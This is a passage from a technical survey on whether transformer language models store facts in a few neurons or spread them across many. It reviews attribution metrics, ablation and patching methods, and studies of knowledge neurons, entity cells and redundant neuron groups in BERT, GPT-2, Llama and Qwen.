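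The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, runs from 0, when all neurons have equal scores, to nearly 1, when one neuron has the entire total. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) defines it in the usual way, as twice the area between the straight line that equal scores would produce and the curve formed by sorting the scores from lowest to highest and plotting their running share of the total. As *CHOQOLATE* (2026) notes, multiplying every score by the same number leaves the coefficient unchanged, which makes it easier to compare models whose scores are on different scales.

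The coefficient's drawback is that it depends heavily on how many neurons the researcher includes. In the example, it falls from 0.47 to 0.30 when calculated over the nine neurons, but barely changes when calculated over all of BERT-base's neurons, with the rest at zero. Rules of thumb from other settings therefore don't apply. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025), which applies the coefficient to parts of a model's internal space, treats values above 0.6 as well concentrated. But its examples involve about a dozen parts, and with tens of thousands of neurons, the coefficient could easily exceed 0.6 even for a fact spread across many of them.

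Niu and colleagues proposed a measure that compares the patterns of scores across prompts. They scale each prompt's list of scores to length 1, combine the n lists into a matrix and take its largest singular value, σ. The measure, (σ² − 1)/(n − 1), is 1 if all the patterns are identical up to scale and 0 if they are orthogonal. It needs no threshold, but it measures consistency rather than concentration, so a fact spread evenly over the same 1,000 neurons on every prompt would get a 1.

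Niu and colleagues also used these measures on grammar, such as the choice between "this" and "these" before a noun, and got results in the same range as those for facts. High localisation is therefore not a sign that the neurons hold factual knowledge in particular.

### One input or a whole dataset

Counts also depend on whether researchers count neurons separately for each input or count every neuron that exceeds the threshold for at least one input in a dataset. Suppose each of 1,000 questions has five above-threshold neurons. The count per input is 5, but the dataset count can range from 5, if all the questions share the same neurons, to 5,000, if no two questions share any. The dataset count reflects both how many neurons each question uses and how much those neurons vary between questions.

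Dataset counts can only grow as researchers add inputs, and they are sensitive to rare events. A neuron that passes on one input in 1,000 has a 95% chance of passing at least once in a dataset of 3,000. Reichman and Heck's layer-by-layer plots show the number of neurons that pass for at least one example, while their table of sample questions gives a separate count for each question.

Yao and colleagues instead calculated the percentage of inputs on which each neuron exceeded the threshold, which makes datasets of different sizes comparable. The sum of these percentages over all neurons is the average number of above-threshold neurons per input. For example, if 100 neurons each exceed the threshold on 5% of inputs, the average is five.

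### What to attribute in a retriever

Integrated gradients can only be applied to a single output number. For a language model, the probability of the correct word is an obvious choice. A dense retriever turns a question into an embedding, which in BERT-base is a vector of 768 numbers, so the researcher must first reduce this vector to one number.

The choice matters even in a small example. Suppose the right passage's embedding is (1, 2) and a wrong passage's is (1, 0). Neuron A adds (2, 0) to the question's embedding, and neuron B adds (0, 1). The retriever ranks passages by their dot product with the question's embedding.

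| Number to explain | Score of neuron A | Score of neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the embedding's coordinates | 2 | 1 |
| Dot product with the right passage | 2 | 2 |
| Right passage's lead over the wrong one | 0 | 2 |

Neuron A is more important by the first measure, but it doesn't affect which passage ranks higher. Only the third measure compares the right answer with an alternative, as a word probability does automatically. The third measure also depends on which wrong passage the researcher picks.

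According to Yao and colleagues, Reichman and Heck did not clearly specify which quantity they attributed. Yao and colleagues considered a standard measure of search quality and the change in the embedding, and chose the latter after studying the published plots. Search quality would be hard to use with gradients because it changes only when passages swap places in the ranking. But the change in an embedding is a vector, and Yao and colleagues' written description does not say how they turned it into a single number. They acknowledge that the attribution method may not be reliable for dense retrieval.

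The problem does not arise for cross-encoders, which read a question and a passage together and output one relevance score. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) scored neurons in three of these models in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* They moved the whole input gradually from a neutral baseline to the real text and credited each neuron with the part of the output change that passed through it. They then averaged the scores over many inputs, which shows which neurons matter for judging relevance in general but not which matter for a particular fact.

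### Attribution with log-probabilities

Gradients take a lot of computation in large models. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, proposed a cheaper score that needs only one ordinary run of the model. Let h be the residual stream just before a neuron adds its vector v. They convert both h and h + v into word probabilities, as if the model stopped at that point, and take the difference for the correct word:

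score = log p(word | h + v) − log p(word | h)

Yu and Ananiadou compared their score with seven other quick scores by switching off the ten neurons that each one ranked highest. In Llama-7B, a 2023 model, switching off the neurons chosen by their score lowered the average probability of the correct word from 21.5% to 9.2%. Switching off the neurons with the largest coefficients raised it slightly, to 22.9%. They did not compare their score with integrated gradients or activation patching.

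Using logarithms also changes which layers a fact appears to be in. When the researchers scored Llama-7B's neurons by the increase in probability, the top neurons were all in layers 23 to 31 (of 32, numbered from 0). When they used the increase in log-probability, the top neurons were spread over layers 17 to 31. Probability rises mostly in the last layers, but its logarithm starts rising steadily earlier, so earlier layers get more credit.

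The score measures only what a neuron adds directly to the answer. A neuron in an early layer may contribute by activating neurons in later layers, so it can score close to zero even if the answer depends on it. Yu and Ananiadou developed a second score to find these neurons. Switching off the 1,000 neurons in the earlier layers that ranked highest on this score lowered the correct word's probability by 95% on average, so a count based only on direct contributions would have left out a large part of the mechanism.

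The same neuron scores for Llama-7B can make factual knowledge look concentrated or spread out, depending on whether the total they are compared with includes negative scores. For prompts whose answer was a language, the top 100 of about 350,000 feed-forward neurons had a combined score of 6.4. The scores of all the neurons added up to only 2.5, because negative scores cancelled nearly all of the positive ones. The positive scores alone added up to 77.4, and the top 100 neurons made up only 8% of that. The other five kinds of answer showed the same pattern, with the top 100 making up between 7% and 10% of the positive total.

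A common measure of concentration is the top k neurons' share of the total score. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the sum of only the positive scores as the total. This prevents shares above 100%, which can occur when the total includes negative scores, but it also gives weight to many small contributions that other neurons cancel. Neither total is correct in general, so a study should report the share under both.

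### Removing neurons together

An ablation curve directly measures the neurons' joint effect. Researchers rank neurons by some score, switch off the top one, then the top two, and so on, and record how the model's answer changes. The curve separates all three cases of the toy model from the first section, because the answer disappears after one removal in case A, two in case B and six in case C.

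The curve gives only an upper limit on how many neurons must be removed to destroy the answer, because a better ranking might do it with fewer. When Yu and Ananiadou switched off the top 200 attention neurons and top 100 feed-forward neurons for each sentence in Llama-7B, the correct word's probability fell by 99.6%. Switching off 300 random neurons had almost no effect. This shows that a small set of neurons can be necessary for the answer, but not that it is sufficient, since those neurons may depend on thousands of others. Random neurons are also a weak baseline. A stricter test would measure how well the model still recalls other facts, because removing neurons that many facts share would impair recall of all of them.

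Results also depend on whether researchers record the model's probabilities or its answers. Niu and colleagues found that switching off the neurons in BERT associated with singular or plural nouns clearly shifted the probabilities but reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between the two forms.

Researchers may switch a neuron off by setting its activation to zero, to its average over a dataset, or to its value on another prompt. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts these methods on a common scale, using pairs of true and false statements that are otherwise identical. On this scale, +1 is the neuron's normal activation, 0 is the midpoint between its activations on the two statements, and −1 is its activation on the opposite statement. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. When the model reads the true statement,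 setting the neuron to zero corresponds to −2, well past the −1 that would fully reverse the signal. Setting it to a dataset average of 5 corresponds to +0.5, which leaves half of the signal in place. The two methods could give very different impressions of how much the answer depends on the neuron.

### Compensation by other components

Ablation can also underestimate a component's importance because the rest of the model compensates for its removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that during factual recall, ablating one attention layer led another to increase its contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation to be imperfect and noisy across ordinary training text. Compensation makes a concentrated fact look more distributed than it is, because removing the component that normally supplies the answer does less damage than it otherwise would.

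Ahmad and colleagues argue that many backup components, usually interpreted as switching on when something fails, were already active and pushing in the opposite direction. Suppose a neuron contributes 5 towards the right answer, and a later neuron always subtracts 40% of whatever the first one contributes. The total is 3. Removing the first neuron also removes the subtraction, so the total falls by 3 instead of 5. The second neuron still subtracts 40% of the first one's contribution, which is now zero, but the smaller drop makes it look as if something has compensated for the other 2.

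Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models from 2024 that had to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. They varied these neurons' signal in steps and measured how 81 later units responded. For 68 of them, the contribution was reliably linear in the signal's strength. Of these, 52 opposed the main neurons and 16 reinforced them. Lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the responses at intermediate strengths well.

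A unit that switched on only after a failure would have stayed flat and then risen, so the straight lines favour their explanation. But they selected the later units for having weights linked to words for truth or falsehood, so the 52 to 16 split may not be typical. Judging a statement is also a different task from supplying a missing fact, and the result does not rule out true backups.

### Activation patching

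Researchers can also apply activation patching, of which causal tracing is one form, to single neurons. They might run "The capital of France is" but replace one neuron's activation with its activation on "The capital of Italy is". If the probability of "Rome" rises relative to "Paris", the neuron carries information that distinguishes the two countries. A neuron that only promotes city names would have similar activations on both prompts, so swapping them would make little difference, whereas switching the neuron off would have a larger effect.

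The result depends on the comparison prompt. Changing "France" to "Italy" reveals neurons that identify the country, while changing "capital" to "currency" reveals neurons that identify the relation. Neurons with the same activation on both prompts go undetected, even if the model could not answer without them. Patching a single neuron may also have little effect if other neurons carry the same information. Patching a whole group of activations from the France prompt into the Italy prompt tests whether that group is enough to produce "Paris".

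Patching every neuron in BERT-base separately would take 36,864 runs for each pair of prompts, and Vast and colleagues decided against patching because it is hard to scale. Attribution patching is a shortcut that estimates every neuron's contribution at once by multiplying the difference between its two activations by the gradient. Vast and colleagues point out that it can miss neurons that matter. One reason is that a neuron's curve can be flat at its real activation, as in the earlier example, where the gradient gave an estimate of 0.03 but the true contribution was 0.49. Researchers can use the shortcut to narrow down the candidates and then patch those individually, but the final count will still leave out any neuron the shortcut missed.

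## Facts that depend on a few neurons

Dai and colleagues developed their scoring method to test whether BERT expresses each fact through a small set of feed-forward neurons, which they called knowledge neurons. Their results remain the best-known evidence for concentrated storage, though later researchers have disputed what the neurons do. More recently, researchers have looked for neurons that respond to an entity, such as Barack Obama, regardless of which fact about it the prompt is meant to elicit.

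### Knowledge neurons in BERT

Dai and colleagues took their facts from ParaRel, a collection of sentence templates that experts wrote for testing language models. They kept 34 relations with at least four templates each, which gave them 27,738 facts and 253,448 prompts. Each prompt had a blank for BERT to fill with a single word. For the fact (Ireland, capital, Dublin), they identified two knowledge neurons, one in layer 9 and one in layer 10. For (Kuwait, continent, Asia), they identified four, the lowest in layer 6. Most knowledge neurons were in the top few of BERT's 12 layers.

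The average of 4.13 neurons per fact was largely determined by tuning, so the neurons' effect on the answer is more informative than their number. Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. These are relative changes, so a probability of 60% would fall to about 43% or rise to about 79%. The researchers repeated the test with a similar number of neurons chosen for high activation alone. Setting these to zero lowered the probability by only 1.47%, and doubling their activations lowered it by 1.27%.

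A 29% drop is large for about four neurons out of 36,864. But 71% of the probability remains, so most facts don't resemble case A of the toy model, in which removing one neuron destroys the answer. Dai and colleagues noted that they would need to manipulate more neurons for a relation whose neurons are more widely spread. Because they tested one fixed set per fact, their results don't show whether removing ten or a thousand neurons would have eliminated the answer.

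The neurons were only partly specific to their facts. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, nearly a third of a typical set, while facts with different relations shared almost none. Some of a fact's neurons may therefore respond to the relation or to the type of answer, such as a city.

Dai and colleagues also checked how the neurons respond to ordinary text. They used Bing to collect about 210,000 texts that mention both the subject and the object of a fact, and blanked out the object. The activation of a fact's neurons averaged 0.485 on these texts, compared with 0.019 on texts that mention only the subject and −0.018 on random ones. Activation also varied among the texts that mention both. The two Irish neurons averaged 5.77 on a sentence that describes Dublin as Ireland's capital and largest city, but 1.27 on one that praises it as a destination.

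The comparison texts mention only the subject, and the researchers blanked out a random word in them, which could be a verb or a preposition. A neuron that activates whenever a place name belongs in the blank would therefore also distinguish the two groups of texts. Texts about the capitals of other countries would have been a better control, because they would have shown how much of the activation is specific to Ireland.

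### Editing facts through their neurons

If a few neurons carry a fact, changing them should change the model's answer. Dai and colleagues tested this on ten facts per relation. They excluded any neuron linked to 10% or more of the facts with the same relation, then edited the value vectors of the others. They subtracted the word vector of the old answer from each value vector and added eight times the word vector of a new answer. The old answer stopped being the model's top prediction in 48.5% of cases, and the new answer became the top prediction in 34.4%. The same edit to random neurons gave 4.7% and 0%.

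This kind of edit can work even if the neurons never stored the old answer. The new value vector points strongly towards the new word, so any neuron active at the blank will promote that word. Random neurons are a weak baseline because many of them are barely active on a given prompt. Editing neurons with equally high activations but low attribution scores would have shown whether the edit works better on knowledge neurons than on other active neurons.

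The researchers also tried to erase whole relations that can involve sensitive personal information. For each relation, they found the 20 neurons that appeared most often among its facts and set their value vectors to zero. They measured the effect in perplexity, which rises as the right answers become less probable. A perplexity of 28 corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 28.

| Relation erased | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change for other relations |
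|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | +1.1% |
| Country of citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | +4.3% |
| Work location | 58 | 140 | +10.1% |

In every case, zeroing the 20 neurons changed the targeted relation much more than the others, so those neurons did matter more for that relation. But this only weakened the relation without erasing it, and BERT gave some of the right answers very little probability to begin with. The typical probability of the right answer fell from 0.07% to 0.03% for places of birth, and from 3.6% to 2.6% for citizenship, which had the highest starting probability.

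### The same method applied to grammar

Niu and colleagues tested whether the method finds anything specific to facts by applying it to grammar in BERT, GPT-2 (2019) and LLaMA-2 (2023). In one test, BERT had to choose between "this", "that", "these" and "those" before a noun, as in "Carl cures ___ horses". The researchers took 283 pairs of one of these words and a noun, placed each pair in 1,000 sentences, and searched for neurons as Dai and colleagues had. They found the same layer 9 neuron for every pair with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". They found a layer 10 neuron for most of the singular pairs and none of the plural ones. Grammar neurons, like knowledge neurons, were mostly in the upper layers.

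Switching off the plural neuron made other plural words less likely, including "two", "both" and "several". It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but occurs more often with plural ones. Niu and colleagues therefore argue that the neuron reflects which words tend to appear together rather than a rule of grammar.

A knowledge neuron could promote "Dublin" whenever a text mentions Ireland, without encoding the fact that Dublin is the capital. The web texts are evidence against this, because the neurons linked to Ireland's capital were much less active on a sentence that contained both names but did not say that Dublin is the capital. However, Dai and colleagues chose the sentences with the highest and lowest activations as examples, so the contrast may not be typical.

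The number of grammar neurons also depended on which word was missing. When BERT had to supply the noun instead of a determiner such as "this" or "these", Niu and colleagues listed more than 20 neurons for singular nouns and more than 20 for plural ones. Both tasks follow the same rule, but the determiner task has only four possible answers, while the noun task has a great many. The small number of possible answers may therefore explain some of the concentration that the method finds. The same could apply to facts, since a relation such as "continent" has far fewer possible answers than "place of birth".

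The effects on grammar were weaker in LLaMA-2. Niu and colleagues attribute this to each neuron mattering less in a larger model. For facts, they cite Yunzhi Yao and colleagues (2023), who found that editing facts through knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Dai and colleagues' result of 34.4% falls within that range. If a handful of neurons held all of a fact, such edits should succeed more often.

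Niu and colleagues also examined ROME, an editing method from 2022 that changes the weights of a feed-forward layer instead of picking out single neurons. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2, ROME produced the new answer to the prompt used for the edit 96% to 100% of the time, but the change often failed to carry over to related statements. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

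On this evidence, Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as knowledge. If a fact is just a subject-relation-object triple, a pattern that reliably produces "Dublin" after a question about Ireland's capital is a stored fact, even if it works in only one direction. Niu and colleagues also require, among other things, that a fact hold in reverse and when synonyms replace its words. The editing failures are also weak evidence about the original facts, since an edit can add a narrow new association without changing whatever the model used before.

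### The last layer of GPT-2

*Darkness Visible* argues instead that supposed knowledge neurons do general work that has little to do with particular facts. It is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it covers only the last of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, a decoder from 2019. It uses activations on 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text to identify 27 neurons that appear to adjust predictions in general. Seven are active on most tokens. Most of the other 20 fire in more specific circumstances, such as at the start of a paragraph, but five are almost always active together and promote common words such as "the", "in" and "and".

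In the preprint's replication of Dai and colleagues' method on 20 factual prompts, the eight neurons that kept recurring all belonged to this group of 27. On average, the group accounted for 7.3 of each prompt's 20 highest-scoring neurons, compared with an expected 0.18 if 20 neurons were drawn at random from the layer. The preprint acknowledges that this comparison exaggerates the result, because neurons with a large influence on everything tend to score highly on any prompt. The recurrence of the same neurons across unrelated answers is more informative.

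Niu and colleagues' lists of grammar neurons provide some independent support. They include about 20 neurons from the last layer of the same model, and four of those (numbers 1611, 2044, 2173 and 2910) belong to the group of 27. The overlap expected by chance is about 0.2 neurons. At least in this layer, the method seems to find the same general-purpose neurons for both facts and grammar.

Switching off each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the right answer's probability by an average of 8 percentage points. The probability rose for 17 of the 20 prompts, barely changed for two and fell for one. *Darkness Visible* attributes the rise to competition between words. GPT-2 could continue "The capital of France is" with "the" or "a", so removing neurons that promote such words leaves more probability for "Paris". These neurons still help GPT-2 predict ordinary text, since switching off 20 of the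 27 raised its perplexity by 2.1%.

The rise is surprising because, when neurons are scored one at a time, switching off any neuron with a positive score lowers the right answer's probability. One possible explanation is that the neurons were ranked by the absolute size of their scores, so the top 20 included neurons that make the right answer less likely. Another is that the 20 neurons interact.

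A further test ran 160 factual prompts using the layer's other neurons, about 3,040 of them. Their combined output ranked the right answer among its top ten words for only 18 prompts, and for none of the 15 about capitals. So GPT-2 doesn't seem to look up capitals in its last layer. The preprint goes further and argues that the attention layers supply the facts, while the last feed-forward layer only adjusts the result. But any of the 11 earlier feed-forward layers could also have contributed the facts.

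*Darkness Visible* doesn't establish whether knowledge neurons in BERT also do this general work. Dai and colleagues' results suggest a difference, because switching off BERT's knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the right answer instead of raising it. They also searched every layer and kept only neurons that scored highly across several wordings of a fact, whereas *Darkness Visible* took the top 20 for each prompt. Because the preprint tested only 20 prompts on one layer of one small model, it is better evidence of a weakness in the attribution method than of how language models store facts.

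### Neurons that respond to an entity

Dai and colleagues varied the wording of prompts about the same fact. Yona and colleagues instead varied what the prompt asked about the same entity, using phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and looked for neurons that respond consistently to Trump in all of them. They call these neurons entity cells, by analogy with the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one familiar person.

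For each prompt, the researchers recorded every feed-forward neuron's activation at the last token of the entity's name. Some neurons are always more active than others, so they subtracted each neuron's average activation on 399 generic prompts and divided by its standard deviation on those prompts. This gives a standardised activation, z. They then calculated a stability score for each neuron across the prompts about one entity:

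S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

(A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The neuron with the highest score became the candidate for that entity's cell. If a neuron has z values of 8 and 12 on two prompts, its mean is 10, its standard deviation is 2 and its score is 50. Values of 0 and 20 have the same mean but a standard deviation of 10, so the score is 10. The formula can also favour a weak neuron whose values happen to be close together. For example, values of 2.0 and 2.1 give a score of 84. Such coincidences become less likely with more prompts, but Yona and colleagues used only two per entity, and they acknowledge that this can make the choice of neuron unstable.

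They applied the method to 200 popular entities from PopQA, a set of questions built from Wikidata, in seven models. In Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model with 28 layers, 99% of the top neurons were in layers 0 to 5. The two exceptions were the neurons for "Power" and "Saw", which are also ordinary English words.

The search covered all 28 layers, so the method did not force this result. The stability score may still favour early layers, because attention has had fewer layers in which to bring information about words such as "origin" and "role" to the name's last token. A steady response alone is weak evidence that the model uses the neuron to recall anything, and the tests that intervene on the neuron are stronger evidence.

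In the first of these tests, Yona and colleagues multiplied the activation of each entity's candidate neuron by a negative number. The neuron passed if the model lost much of its ability to recall facts about the entity but otherwise worked normally. The candidate passed for 131 of the 200 entities. Candidates for places passed more often (56 of 82) than candidates for people (26 of 48). The candidates for some very well-known entities failed, including China, Berlin and George Washington. Reversing an activation does more damage than removing it, so some of the 131 might have failed a test that switched the neuron off.

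The researchers next varied the names. Most misspellings and alternative forms of "Barack Obama" led to the same top neuron as the standard form. The abbreviation and full name of the FBI also shared a top neuron, as did the names for Paris in several languages. The researchers tested only a few names this way, but a neuron that detected only one sequence of tokens would not have responded to all these forms.

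The cells also remained after instruction tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to follow requests. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 190 of the 200 entities had the same top neuron as in the original model, and 123 candidates passed the ablation test.

### Activating a cell without its entity

The ablation test shows that changing a cell can disrupt recall. To test whether a cell can also produce recall, Yona and colleagues removed the entity's name from the question, as in "Who is the spouse of X?" They replaced the internal vector at X with an average over many entities, which represents a generic entity. They then set the Obama cell to a value based on its activation when a prompt names Obama. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

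There were 262 questions about the 131 entities that had passed the ablation test. The model answered 109 correctly when the question contained the real name, and the comparison was limited to these. With the average vector alone, it answered 1.8% correctly, and adding the cell of a different entity left the score unchanged. Adding the right cell raised it to 63.3%, or 69 of the 109 questions. One neuron was usually as good as several, since 41 of the 79 entities in this part of the evaluation passed with one neuron and 42 passed with up to five.

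This is strong evidence that the cells carry information about particular entities, because a general boost to early neurons would also have improved results in the wrong-cell control. However, the 63.3% figure is favourable because it covers only entities that had already passed one test and questions the model could already answer.

The researchers also tuned the injection strength separately for each entity, trying nine settings from 1 to 200 and keeping the best. The setting multiplies the neuron's normal distance from the average, so a setting of 1 gives the value the neuron normally has for that entity. If the average were 0.5 and the normal value for Obama 2.5, a setting of 200 would inject a value of 400.5. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that this tuning may make the results look better than a fixed strength would. The experiment shows that a strong enough injection into one neuron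 can recover many answers, but not that the neuron can do so at its normal activation.

### Entity cells in other models

Results were much weaker outside the Qwen family. The table compares Qwen2.5-7B with four models from 2023 and 2024. A cell passed the injection test here if injecting it brought the answer's probability to at least 30% of its value with the real name, and made the answer more likely than injecting nothing or injecting the wrong cell did.

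| Model | Cells that passed the ablation test, of 200 | Of those, passed the injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In the four other models, the top neurons were generally deeper and spread over more layers, and alternative names for an entity led to the same neuron in only 30% to 50% of attempts. OLMo-7B had the best injection results of the four, but suppressing a neuron also impaired its recall of the control entity. Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, had candidate neurons in early layers for all 200 entities, but intervening on them had weaker effects than in Qwen2.5-7B.

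Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data might explain why the cells are clearest in Qwen2.5, but they did not test this. Their search also looks only for single neurons. A model that identifies Obama through ten neurons together could produce poor results in these tests even if the group was very reliable. The weak results in other models therefore show that single-neuron access is uncommon in them, but do not rule out that they identify entities through small groups of neurons.

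### Whether a cell holds an entity's facts

An entity cell could affect recall in two ways. Its value vector might already contain the facts, with one component that leads to "Michelle" and another that leads to "Hawaii". Or it might only identify Obama for later layers that supply the facts. In both cases, ablation would impair recall and injection could restore it.

Capacity does not rule out the first possibility. Each neuron in Qwen2.5-7B has two input vectors and one output vector, each with 3,584 parameters. At the roughly 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, the output vector alone could hold about 7,000 bits, enough for several hundred short facts.

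Some entities share a top neuron, which makes it less likely that one neuron holds all the facts about one entity. In Yona and colleagues' appendix, Japan and the Empire of Japan have the same top neuron, as do Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. A city and a football club have very different facts, so if the shared neuron stored both sets, the model would need something else to select the right set. The search may have led to the same neuron because the names in each pair end with the same word and the researchers measured activations at the end of the name. But the final word does not fully determine the top neuron, since Mexico and New Mexico have different ones.

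Yona and colleagues favour the second possibility, describing the cells as points of access to factual circuits distributed across the model. In Qwen2.5-7B, more than 20 layers come after the cells and could add the facts. This fits their view but doesn't prove it, because information in the residual stream can also pass through later layers largely unchanged.

Activation patching could test this more directly. Researchers could activate the Obama cell at X but replace the outputs of the later feed-forward layers at that position with those from a prompt about Donald Trump. If the model then named Melania Trump as the spouse, the later layers would be supplying the content. If it still named Michelle Obama, the more likely source would be the cell's own output or the attention layers that read it.

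If the cells only provide access, Qwen2.5-7B could use a few neurons to access facts about an entity while storing those facts across many. The model may also have more than one way to access them. Troy and Helen of Troy share a top neuron, which passed the ablation test for Troy but failed it for Helen, so the model can probably retrieve some facts about Helen without that neuron.

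## Facts that depend on several neuron sets and layers

If a model still recalls a fact after losing a neuron that normally helps recall it, other parts of the model must be able to compensate. In case C of the toy model, either of two groups of four neurons could produce the answer alone. Researchers have looked for similar redundancy in real models, both among knowledge neurons and whole layers.

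### Degenerate knowledge neurons

In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) proposed that different sets of neurons can express the same fact, while each set also expresses other facts. They called the neurons in these sets degenerate knowledge neurons, after a term in biology for structurally different parts that can do the same job.

Suppose a fact has ten knowledge neurons. Suppressing only neurons 1 and 2, or only neurons 3, 4 and 5, hardly changes the probability of the right answer, but suppressing all five lowers it sharply. Chen and colleagues interpret this to mean that both sets express the fact and the model needs at least one of them. Each set may also help with other facts that the model would lose without that set, so neither is simply a spare copy.

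They formally define a set of knowledge neurons as degenerate if suppressing any part of it lowers the answer's probability by no more than a low threshold, while suppressing all of it lowers the probability by more than a high threshold. Ten neurons have 1,024 subsets and 20 have over a million, so the researchers limited their search to pairs. Their algorithm suppresses each neuron alone and keeps those whose suppression lowers the probability only slightly. It then suppresses the remaining neurons two at a time and records every pair that causes a large drop. With ten neurons, this takes at most 45 pair tests.

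The toy model shows two ways this algorithm can go wrong. In case B, removing any one neuron preserves the answer but removing any two does not, so all six pairs pass the test even though no neuron can produce the answer alone. In case C, removing any two neurons preserves the answer, so no pair passes even though the storage is redundant. The pairs that the algorithm finds in real models therefore show that neurons can partly compensate for each other, but not that each one holds the fact.

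Chen and colleagues found such pairs in multilingual versions of BERT and GPT. Because a multilingual model might store a fact once per language, they also searched the monolingual models BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019) and found pairs there too.

The definition doesn't address whether the neurons also serve other facts, but one experiment provides indirect evidence. The researchers identified degenerate neurons from some facts with a given relation, then used the neurons' average activation to classify other statements with that relation as true or false. In English, this gave BERT an F1 score (which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.535, compared with 0.460 when the model classified the statements itself. GPT-2 improved from 0.021 to 0.415, but mainly because on its own it had classified almost every statement as true. The neurons seem to respond to more than one fact,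 but they may be responding to the relation, which would make them unlikely to be a second copy of any particular fact.

### Finding larger groups

In *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) searched each fact's knowledge neurons in GPT-2 and Llama 2 (2023) for groups of any size, not only pairs. They assumed that strongly connected neurons are more likely to express a fact together.

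The method defines the distance between two neurons in neighbouring layers as 1 divided by the absolute weight of their connection. For neurons further apart, it adds the distances along the shortest route through other knowledge neurons. Suppose the connection between neurons a and b has a weight of 0.5, the one between b and c 0.4, and the one between b and d 0.1. The distances are then 2, 2.5 and 10. The method gradually raises a distance limit and joins neurons that fall within it. Neurons a and b form a cluster when the limit reaches 2, c joins at 2.5 and d joins at 10. The cluster {a, b} therefore lasts for 0.5 units and {a, b, c} for 7.5. The method keeps clusters that last more than half as long as the longest-lasting one, which here leaves {a, b, c}. It then discards any cluster if the model gives the right answer a probability below 0.3 when that cluster is active.

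The distances are a rough guide to how neurons interact. No single weight connects neurons in different transformer blocks, because one writes to the residual stream and the other reads from it. The nearest equivalent is the dot product of the first neuron's value vector and the second's key vector, which leaves out the effect of attention in between. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their distance also ignores the sign of a connection, so a neuron that strongly inhibits another counts as close to it.

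The suppression test provides better evidence than the distances. The researchers suppressed a fact's groups one after another and recorded the relative fall in the answer's probability. The fall generally stayed below 20% while at least one group remained, then jumped to between 40% and 60% when they suppressed the last one. The probability would have fallen more steadily if each group had added its own share, so the pattern fits case C better than case B, particularly for facts with many groups. But around half of the probability remained after they had suppressed every group, so the groups don't account for all of the model's recall.

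To compare clustering methods, Chen and colleagues took the fall after suppressing all the groups, subtracted the average of the earlier falls and divided by their standard deviation. Their method averaged 26.8 on this measure in GPT-2, compared with 8.7 for the best alternative. In Llama 2 the gap was much smaller, 11.6 to 10.5. The division makes these scores hard to interpret. If the fall is 9% after one suppression, 11% after two and 50% after all three, the score is 40. If the first two figures are 5% and 15%, the score is only 8, although the final fall is still 40 percentage points above the earlier average. Facts with only two groups have no standard deviation to divide by, so the researchers used the difference alone, and the averages mix the two scales.

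The researchers also tested whether the groups make a model more robust to typing errors, by replacing, adding or deleting a random token in each question. These errors normally had little effect on the probability of the right answer, but they lowered it by roughly 30% to 50% after the researchers suppressed the degenerate neurons. Errors lowered it less when the researchers suppressed other knowledge neurons instead. Redundancy may help because different groups respond to different parts of a question, so one group can still work when an error disables another.

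### Where fine-tuning writes new facts

Chen and colleagues next tested whether the same neurons change when a model learns something new. They identified degenerate neurons using facts dated 2018. They then took facts with the same subjects and relations but dated 2019, and replaced the answers with false ones so that the models could not have learned them already. Finally, they trained all of each model's weights on short passages containing these invented facts.

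About 80% of the degenerate neurons in GPT-2 and 82% in Llama 2 changed substantially, compared with 61% and 52% of other knowledge neurons and 3% and 0.6% of random neurons. Each percentage is the share of a group that changed, not the group's share of all changes. If the random sample is representative, about 1,200 of GPT-2's 36,864 feed-forward neurons changed, and degenerate neurons could be a small minority of those.

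Chen and colleagues argue that the overlap is informative because they grouped the neurons by their weights before any training on the new facts. But they had first selected the neurons by attribution scores on questions about the same subjects and relations, and such neurons tend to be active on texts about these subjects. The gradient for a neuron's value vector is proportional to the neuron's coefficient, so active neurons would be likely to change more in any case. This could explain why knowledge neurons changed so much more than random ones, but it explains less well why degenerate neurons changed more than other knowledge neurons.

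In a further experiment, the researchers trained only selected neurons and froze the rest. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 2.

| Neurons trained | New facts | New facts, reworded | Old facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degenerate neurons | 68.2% | 59.9% | 62.9% |
| Other knowledge neurons | 64.7% | 51.9% | 60.8% |
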